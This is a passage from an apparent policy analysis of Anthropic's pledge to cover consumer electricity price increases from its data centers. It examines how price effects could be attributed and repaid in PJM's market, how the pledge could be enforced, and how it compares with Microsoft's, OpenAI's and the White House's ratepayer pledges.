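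The same question arises in dividing a price increase between data centers and everything else that tightens the market. The monitor removes data centers from its calculation but leaves in the closure of old power plants, which in effect treats data centers as the last to arrive. An analyst who included the data centers and assumed the old plants had stayed open could attribute much of the same increase to the closures.

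The same problem arises on a smaller scale among Anthropic's own sites. In the example, a company that owned both data centers would pay for 2 units if the experts assessed each one separately, as if it came first, and for 4 if they assessed them together. Assessing all of a company's sites in one market together is fairer, since the company decided to build them all.

### Price caps and data centers nobody has built

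When PJM's capacity auction clears at its price cap, whether Anthropic owes anything for capacity can depend on the attribution rule. In the auction for 2027, removing the demand of a hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center would still have left PJM short of supply and the price at the cap. The data center would therefore owe nothing if it were treated as the last to arrive, but about $260 million if it paid the average cost per gigawatt for that auction.

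It is hard to argue that a company owes nothing when a price cap keeps prices from rising, because its extra demand still makes the shortage worse. The Belfer Center warns that such caps can lead to rationing, in which households might lose power before industrial customers.

Experts could instead charge Anthropic for the supply needed to make up the shortage. The State of New Jersey reports that PJM estimated a new simple-cycle gas plant would need $663 per megawatt-day in its first year, or $242 million a year for 1 gigawatt. The hypothetical data center already pays about $119 million for capacity, so the remaining cost would be about $123 million, minus whatever the plant earned from selling energy. PJM's estimate relies on construction costs well below those of recent projects, so the actual cost could be higher.

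Most of the capacity cost that the monitor attributes to data centers comes from ones not yet built, so a method that counted costs only after a data center opened would miss most of it. If PJM expected the hypothetical data center in 2028 but it opened in 2030, it would cost other customers about $110 million a year for the two years before it opened. The natural starting point is the first auction whose forecast includes the data center. Customers must pay the auction price even if the demand never appears, so Anthropic should arguably also pay for a site that it cancels after the auction.

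Deciding who pays for speculative projects that have no tenant would be harder. If such a project enters the forecast two years before Anthropic leases it, Anthropic could reasonably accept the costs from the date of the lease, but the developer would be responsible for the earlier increase and has made no pledge to cover it.

### Which customers count

A price effect reaches everyone who buys in the same market, so repayment should cover the whole market, not just the utility's territory. In the earlier illustration, where a data center raised PJM's capacity price by $5, customers in the local zone paid only $18 million of the $250 million in added cost. New Jersey customers, who account for 10% to 12% of PJM's peak demand, would have paid $25 million to $30 million even if the data center were in Illinois.

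Some effects are more local. Energy Central's *Data center demand spike could drive 79% ERCOT North price hike* summarizes a US Energy Information Administration forecast of what would happen if data centers grew very quickly. Prices in 2027 could be about 79% above the baseline in the northern part of the main Texas grid, but only 4% to 5% above it in most regions, including PJM, whose links to neighboring grids help it absorb new demand. Crowded lines can also make prices differ within a single market. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the July 2026 price was about $555 across most of the region but $777 in the zone around Chicago. The model should therefore calculate a separate price change for each zone and multiply it by what customers there buy.

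#### Customers with fixed prices

Leaving out buyers with their own plants or fixed contracts is accurate for a single year, but contracts expire, and a customer who renews at a higher price in 2029 may be paying for demand added in 2027.

In the meantime, someone other than the customer may bear the cost. Zhou and colleagues simulated a Texas electricity retailer that sells at fixed prices. Data centers raised its average purchase cost from $36.50 to $48.10 per megawatt-hour and cut its margin from $42 to $27.50. Households would pay no more until the retailer raised its prices. If Anthropic paid households in the first year, it would compensate people who hadn't yet lost anything and leave the retailer with the loss. It would make more sense to pay when higher costs reach customers' rates, as long as the experts track costs that haven't reached rates yet. According to R Street Institute's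 *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, auction increases pass directly to consumers in some states, so the delay would be short there.

#### Gains and losses

The earlier illustration had a local transmission saving of $59 million a year and a capacity cost of $250 million across the region. The amount owed depends on whether the saving counts:

| Rule | Amount owed per year |
|---|---|
| Subtract all gains from all losses | $191 million |
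| Pay only customers who lose on balance | $232 million |
| Ignore the transmission saving | $250 million |

The first rule would leave people outside the local zone $41 million short, because it would count local customers' gains against their losses. Anthropic promised to cover "electricity price increases that consumers face", and a customer in Maryland faces the same increase whether or not customers in Ohio gain. The second rule fits that wording best. The third would pay some local customers who are already better off.

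Power plant owners gain the most when demand raises the price of electricity. Consumers pay more for electricity that existing plants would have produced anyway, and most of the extra money goes to the owners. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that New Jersey cites, found that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in PJM capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply. If Anthropic repaid consumers, their losses would be covered, but the plant owners would keep the windfall and the region would still be short of power.

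In a tight market, preventing the increase can be much cheaper than repaying it. The simple gas plant would cost $242 million a year for each gigawatt, while a gigawatt of data centers cost other customers about $1.08 billion in the auction for 2025. Building a plant takes time, so companies would still have to repay some of the increase in the early years. But a company that expects to owe that much has a strong financial reason to bring new supply online sooner.

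### Getting the money to consumers

Anthropic would repay millions of electricity customers, most of whom have no contract with it. It could pay them through bill credits, a rate rider or a fund.

A *bill credit* is a one-time or regular deduction on each customer's bill. It is visible and easy to understand, and utilities have given such credits before. California households receive credits funded by the state's carbon market. When the power company Exelon bought the owner of Baltimore Gas and Electric in 2012, Maryland's regulators required Exelon to give each of the utility's residential customers $100. However, equal credits don't match each household's loss, because a price increase adds more to the bill for a large house with electric heating than to the bill for a small apartment.

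A *rider* is a separate charge or credit per kilowatt-hour that a utility can adjust between rate cases. Anthropic would pay the utility, which would lower its other customers' bills by the same total. Customers would receive money in proportion to their energy use, which matches the energy part of the formula closely and the capacity part less closely. A rider on the delivery part of the bill would also reach people who buy electricity from a competing supplier. Each state's commission would have to approve the rider, and customers may not notice a credit of a few cents a month.

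A *fund* would collect the money and spend it on consumers' behalf, for example on insulation or on help with unpaid bills. It could operate across a dozen states without changing anyone's rates, and it could help people who would struggle to pay a higher bill. But it would not repay each person who lost money. Exelon also had to pay for such a fund in Maryland, so a company can combine the methods.

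Any of these has to cover the whole market. If Anthropic paid the $160 million only to customers of a local utility the size of AES Indiana, each would receive about $300 and people elsewhere in the region would receive nothing. For the capacity part, PJM itself may be the best channel. When a congested zone pays a higher capacity price, PJM already credits money to electricity suppliers in proportion to their customers' demand. When certain plants stay open to keep the grid reliable, it also credits their auction revenue to the customers concerned. A similar credit from Anthropic could reach every supplier in the region, but state regulators would have to make sure suppliers passed it on to customers.

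Payments also need a correction at the end of the year. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the effect of the same data centers on wholesale prices ranged from 0.71 to 1.61 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending only on which year's weather they used. *AI for AI* likewise finds that outcomes could vary widely because it is uncertain when data centers and power plants will arrive. Anthropic could pay an estimate in advance, so that customers don't have to wait, and settle the difference once the actual weather, fuel prices and demand are known.

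### Avoiding the estimate altogether

The monitor would prefer a system in which nobody has to make this calculation. In May 2026, it proposed leaving any data center that wasn't running by June 1 out of the regular capacity auctions for 2028 and 2029 (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). These data centers could buy capacity in a separate auction or bring their own new generation. Those that did neither could connect only if they accepted power cuts.

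As Monitoring Analytics described the separate auction in March, only new power plants could sell in it, and each data center would sign a 15-year contract with a particular plant. Monitoring Analytics distinguishes costs that a contract *assigns* to a data center from costs that regulators *allocate* to it, because regulators can later change an allocation and move the cost to other customers. New data centers would then have no effect on capacity prices to estimate. The American Public Power Association, summarizing an earlier version of the idea, notes that the effect of data centers already in the market would remain. Data centers would also continue to affect energy prices.

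PJM still included the forecast data centers in its July 2026 auction. Anthropic could follow the monitor's approach voluntarily by signing long contracts for new capacity before its data centers enter PJM's forecasts. It would then pay a contract price instead of relying on a disputed estimate of its effect on prices. However, the data centers already in those forecasts have raised prices that consumers will pay until at least May 2029.

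## Checking whether the promise is kept and what could enforce it

Even a good estimate of Anthropic's effect on prices would do little for consumers if nobody outside the company could see it or check the payments. In its February announcement, Anthropic promised to "continue to share updates as this work develops". The announcement had no updates on October 30, 2026. As of early December, the company appears not to have published an amount paid, an estimate of its effect on prices, a method for making that estimate, the name of an outside expert, a utility agreement that carries out the pledge, or a progress report.

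### What Anthropic has disclosed since February

The most specific information came from a spokesperson, who told The Register that Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York, are examples of communities "where these commitments apply", according to Briefly's summary of the report, *Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*. Lake Mariner is in Niagara County. Mitchell County is far from Abernathy, the other possible Texas location, so the program may include more than one site in the state. The spokesperson also mentioned a data center in southeast Louisiana but didn't say whether the commitments apply there.

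In August, Anthropic extended the promise to the future sites of Theseus, its platform with Macquarie and GIC. In October, it restated the promise in its stock-offering filing.

There may not have been much to report yet. Lake Mariner, the only partner-developed site known to have opened, had 42 megawatts in August 2026. If Anthropic owed $160 million a year per gigawatt, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 42 megawatts would cost it about $7 million a year. Its payments for grid upgrades would also be hard to see, because they would be in a monthly electricity bill that may go to a landlord.

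That doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't published a method, since it could do so before it owes anything. Choosing early would also be more credible, because a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick the method that costs it least.

Outsiders can't fully check the pledge on their own. The Better Data Center Project could not locate at least a third of Anthropic's contracted capacity, and without a location, nobody can tell which utility's records to check or which customers might be paying more.

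### What the stock-offering filing adds

The filing gives the pledge some legal weight, but mainly for investors. The restated pledge, as Global Data Center Hub reports it, has no dollar figure, unlike Anthropic's $500 million guarantee of a data center provider's power contract.

Federal securities law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement was false or misleading about something important to investors. If Anthropic had described the pledge in that statement while planning to ignore it, shareholders might recover investment losses, but a household with a higher electricity bill could not use that law.

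Even shareholders might struggle to show that the pledge was important enough to investors. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Global Data Center Hub reports. At that rate, it would spend $17.8 billion a year. The hypothetical data center's $160 million a year is less than 1% of that, and the $798 million in the tight-market example is about 4.5%. The cost of the pledge could therefore be large for a region's consumers and still look minor to investors.

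One statement in the filing could help consumer advocates. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in a November 2 amendment that demand for electricity has grown faster than generating capacity and transmission networks. A large new customer raises prices most under those conditions. But Anthropic was describing an obstacle to its own expansion, and the filing also discusses fuel and power as business risks. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) found the plans for on-site gas in the prospectus, in a risk section titled "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints".

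In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for including little about risks to the public and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. For the electricity pledge, such a document could list each site's grid costs and estimated effect on bills, which ratepayers need to know even if investors may not.

Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation offers another possible way to enforce the pledge. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, its stated public benefit and the best interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". These people could plausibly include ratepayers. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company of Anthropic's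 size they need to own at least $2 million of stock.

Delaware also requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have served their public purpose and the people they affect. Anthropic could account for the pledge in that report, or in the annual report it must file in early 2027 as a listed company. Neither requirement specifically covers electricity prices.

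### Comparison with other pledges

3DTested's *Anthropic commits to covering the rise in electricity costs* describes Anthropic's promise as emulating pledges that Microsoft and OpenAI made in January 2026. Microsoft called its plan *Community-First AI Infrastructure*, and OpenAI called its plan *Stargate Community*, after its Stargate data center program. Plautz reported that the White House was already discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies when Anthropic announced its pledge.

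That agreement became the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Sites developed with partners; leased sites under study | Data centers it builds, owns and operates | Stargate campuses | Signers' data centers |
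| Grid costs | 100% of upgrades needed to connect | Will ask for rates that cover the infrastructure it needs | Will pay its own way under local plans | All new delivery infrastructure, including network upgrades |
| New supply | Will work to match its needs | Will work with utilities to add supply when needed | New power or storage, depending on the site | Will build, bring or buy supply for new demand and pay the full cost |
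| Price effects | Will estimate and cover them where new generation isn't online | General aim of not raising prices | General aim of not raising prices | General aim of not raising prices |
| Unused power | No specific promise | No specific promise in January | No specific promise in January | Will pay whether or not it uses the power |
| Enforcement | None in the pledge | Depends on approved rates | Depends on local agreements | None in the pledge; depends on negotiated rates |

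Of the four pledges, only Anthropic's includes a specific promise to estimate and repay market price effects. The White House pledge addresses infrastructure costs directly but market prices only through new supply, which may arrive years after the data center.

The White House pledge is stronger than Anthropic's on new supply and unused power. Its signers promise to pay for new generation, while Anthropic promises to work toward it. The signers also promise to pay for power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use it. If the hypothetical data center closed after five years, a signer that honored the pledge would have to pay the remaining $235 million for its grid upgrade. Anthropic's pledge to pay through monthly charges doesn't clearly cover charges after a site closes.

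#### Anthropic and the July expansion

On July 23, the White House announced that more than 200 additional participants had joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They included 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic was not among them, and the White House's pledge page still did not list it on November 23, 2026. The page also did not list Fluidstack, TeraWulf, Hut 8 or Nscale, the companies behind most of Anthropic's known dedicated sites.

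Several of Anthropic's other suppliers have signed the White House pledge, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Lambda and xAI, SpaceX's AI business. The pledge therefore applies mainly to rented capacity, where Anthropic's own promise is weakest. New Carlisle and Colossus 1, whose owners have signed, account for 2,265 of the 3,749 megawatts at known sites in the earlier count, or about 60%. The owners of the remaining capacity have not signed. However, signers promised new supply only for new demand, so the pledge may not cover the parts of New Carlisle and Colossus 1 that were running before March.

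The July expansion was partly a response to doubts about enforcement. The White House acknowledges on its page that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, questioned whether the pledge could work when state regulators and electricity buyers and sellers determine prices. It responds that all of these groups have now made commitments. But the state participants are governors, and the utility commissions that set rates are not among the four groups that signed.

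The White House also reports that participating utilities and cooperatives deliver about 80% of the power used by American homes and businesses. That figure doesn't measure the share of data centers with contracts that protect other customers.

Some participants do have such contracts. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) cites Meta's agreement to pay all the costs of connecting its Louisiana data center. It attributes about $2 billion in customer benefits to Entergy's agreement with Amazon in Mississippi. It also forecasts that a typical Georgia household will save more than $100 a year while Southern Company freezes its base rates through 2029. It lists no agreement with Anthropic.

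The size of the savings also depends on what they are measured against. The White House expects arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to return at least $1.4 billion to customers of the Indiana utility company NiSource over 15 years. Citizens Action Coalition objects that Amazon pays less for transmission than steel mills do. Both can be true, because customers can be better off with the data center than without it and still receive less than they would if it paid the ordinary rate.

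### What could make the promise binding

A company's public announcement usually doesn't create a contract. Courts sometimes enforce a promise when somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but a household that just kept paying its electricity bill would struggle to show this. A town that approved a data center because of the pledge might have a better case, especially if it wrote the promise into its agreement with the developer.

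The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A case over this pledge would be difficult because they would need evidence that Anthropic misled people in a way that affected their choices as consumers. Most ratepayers don't buy electricity from Anthropic or choose whether its data centers join their grid.

Other instruments could bind the company more directly:

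| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who could sue or complain |
|---|---|---|
| Utility contract | Google's with AES Indiana and OpenAI's with Georgia Power have approval; no public contract carries out Anthropic's pledge | The utility and the customer that signed; the state commission can also act on approved terms |
| Large-load tariff | Regulators have approved special terms in Indiana and Virginia, among other states | The utility, its customers and consumer advocates |
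| State commission order | Depends on the case; Indiana agreed in September to reconsider AES Indiana's rates | Parties to the case, who can ask for a rehearing and then go to court |
| State law | Indiana requires financial assurances for some projects; New York lawmakers proposed a pause on new data centers by February | Depends on the law; often the commission or attorney general |
| FERC rules | FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan in October; grid operators filed new proposals on November 16 | States, utilities, companies and consumer advocates |
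| Bills in Congress | Under consideration; no federal law requiring data centers to repay price effects appears to have passed | Nobody, until a bill becomes law |

#### Contracts and state regulators

A utility contract would be the quickest way to make the grid commitment enforceable, because Anthropic and the utility could agree to it without waiting for new legislation. The contract could list every upgrade, require Anthropic to pay the final cost and direct the utility to credit those payments to other customers. If Anthropic stopped paying, the utility could sue. Households usually couldn't sue unless the contract gave them that right. However, they or their state's consumer advocate could ask the commission to step in.

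Confidential contracts make the pledge harder to check. In a reply to senators that Senator Warren's office published, Google wrote only that some of its data centers buy electricity under public large-load tariffs, which state commissions approve after public review and comment. Customers can check a public tariff, but they may not know the price in a private contract, as with AES Indiana's agreement with Google.

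Once a commission approves a tariff, every data center that meets its conditions has to pay, including those of companies that never made a pledge. Anthropic could support such tariffs in each state where it has a site and ask commissions to include all network upgrades in the charges.

At a leased site, the tariff or contract may bind only the landlord. Consumers would still be protected if the landlord paid the full cost. Anthropic's own promise would become enforceable only if the company signed the utility agreement, guaranteed the landlord's payments or accepted the charges in its lease.

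State regulators can do much less about market prices outside their territory. A commission in Illinois can't normally order a data center's owner to compensate customers in New Jersey. In the earlier illustration, customers in the local utility zone paid only about 7% of the added capacity cost, so repaying them in full would still leave most of the increase uncovered.

#### Federal rules and bills

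FERC has authority over the regional market, so it is better placed to deal with the other 93%. An agreement on file with FERC could require Anthropic to send money through PJM to electricity suppliers across the region. If Anthropic or PJM broke the agreement, a state or consumer advocate could file a complaint with FERC, as Maryland's consumer advocate did in May over transmission costs. The losing party could then appeal to a federal court.

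FERC hasn't imposed that kind of repayment. Its recent work mostly concerns how data centers connect to the grid and when they must reduce their power use. The proposals that grid operators filed in November may help prevent price increases, but they don't include a way to calculate what one company owes. State regulators would still have to make sure that electricity suppliers passed any repayment on to households.

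Congress could close some of these gaps. In January 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced a bill on data centers' energy costs (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs*, 2026). *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that by July, Congress was working on measures to keep large data centers from shifting grid costs to other customers. A separate Senate bill deals with states' power to require curtailment.

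A law that assigned grid costs to data centers would make the first part of Anthropic's promise mandatory, but it wouldn't necessarily cover increases in market prices. To cover those, Congress would need to choose a method of estimating each company's effect on them or authorize FERC to choose one. Congress would also need to decide who could enforce repayment, since consumers would have less control if only FERC could enforce the law than if states or customers could sue.

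### The arguments over voluntary pledges

Critics of voluntary pledges mainly complain that companies can abandon them, that the wording is often too vague to test, and that the publicity is valuable even if nothing changes. Briefly's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* summarizes a press report whose headline called Anthropic's plan "short on details". The Register objected that the promise would do little to slow the overall increase in prices because it applied to Anthropic's own data centers, which are a small part of the US total.

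In an August article, *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, Mike Jacobs (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the assurances of utilities, data center companies, politicians and regulators "words, not promises". He pointed out that no single official or agency has the authority to keep all data center costs out of consumers' bills. He argued that utilities and data centers could do so themselves but had passed up many opportunities.

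President Trump described the White House pledge as "PR help", which gives some support to the publicity complaint (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). He expanded the pledge in the months before the midterm elections, when opposition to data centers was growing in both parties. Boak reported that the original pledge had done little to reassure voters and that it was unclear whether consumers would see genuine savings.

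Defenders answer that companies can act while governments are still negotiating. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the White House approach as industry self-commitment instead of new legal mandates. The timing supports acting early, since Anthropic made its promise in February, but Congress was still working on bills in July and FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October. Data centers opened during those months, and a company that paid voluntarily could have protected people then.

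*A Pledge for Power*, by CEBA, a trade association of large energy buyers, also defends the companies, arguing that the seven original signers had already contributed to the cost of running the grid for years. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) adds that people who blame data centers for rising prices tend to downplay the role of old infrastructure and cases in which data centers lowered household rates. Both arguments are relevant to how much companies owe, but neither gives ratepayers a way to check whether a particular company has paid.

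A stronger defense of the pledge is that it gives regulators a standard to adopt. Indiana's commission did something close to this when it approved Google's agreements with AES Indiana. A company that has publicly accepted a cost will find it harder to argue before a commission that the same cost is unreasonable. Other companies also have less reason to fear that paying would put them at a disadvantage.

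Anthropic's grid commitment could become a standard in this way because it includes a clear percentage and utilities already keep records of grid costs. Before a regulator could adopt the commitment on price effects, it would have to choose a method for estimating those effects, which customers to repay, and when payments begin.

### The November 2026 votes

Promises like these have not ended public opposition. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

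These votes are limited evidence about electricity pledges. Opponents also raised water use and air pollution, so some people might have voted the same way even if they had been sure their bills would not rise. Communities that hold such votes probably also have more opposition than average. But the votes came nine months after Anthropic's promise and more than three months after the White House expanded its own, and the results give little sign that pledges had won over the communities most concerned.

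The votes may also make pledges easier to enforce. A developer that needs local approval has a reason to accept binding terms, and a town can make a permit or tax agreement depend on them. For example, it could require Anthropic to publish its utility contract or deposit money before construction starts. A town can't change prices across PJM's region, but it can insist on these terms instead of accepting a general promise.

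### A checklist for compliance

Someone who knows which site to look for can already find some of the evidence in PJM's regional plan, utilities' rate filings and state commissions' case records. Anthropic would have to provide much of the rest or let its utilities and landlords provide it. It could now publish the list of sites, the experts' names and the estimation method.

A useful report would give these figures separately for each site and year. If Anthropic published only a national total, an overpayment in one region could hide a shortfall in another. An independent auditor should compare the company's figures with the utilities' records.

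The last column uses the earlier examples for the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center. Its figures show what to look for and are not estimates for a real Anthropic site.

| What to check | Document needed | Figure or term to look for | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Full list of owned, partner-developed and leased sites | Maximum power from the grid and Anthropic's share of it | 1,000 megawatts |
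| Grid upgrades | Utility's connection study and final construction accounts | Total cost, including network upgrades, and the share Anthropic pays | $300 million |
| Protection from double charging | Utility's rate filing | Anthropic's payments, subtracted from other customers' costs | $35 million a year |
| Early closure | Contract or tariff with exit terms | Exit fee and collateral compared with the unpaid balance | $235 million after year 5 |
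| New power | Supply contract, financing date and grid operator's capacity rating | Net-new supply available locally at the peak | 0.32 gigawatts from 3.2 gigawatts of solar |
| Power cuts | Interruptible contract and record of actual cuts | Size, length, notice and any failures to respond | 250 megawatts |
| Price effects | Experts' report, model assumptions and attribution rule | Energy and capacity price changes in each zone | $0.10 per megawatt-hour and $3 per megawatt-day |
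| Repayment | Records of credits from PJM, utilities and electricity suppliers | Amount that reached customers in every affected zone | About $160 million a year, before credit for new supply or power cuts |
| Leased capacity | Relevant lease terms and the landlord's utility agreement | Who pays for upgrades, price effects and unused power | Landlord's charges passed on to Anthropic |
| Independent review | Annual audit and year-end correction | Difference between the amount owed and the amount paid | Zero after correction |
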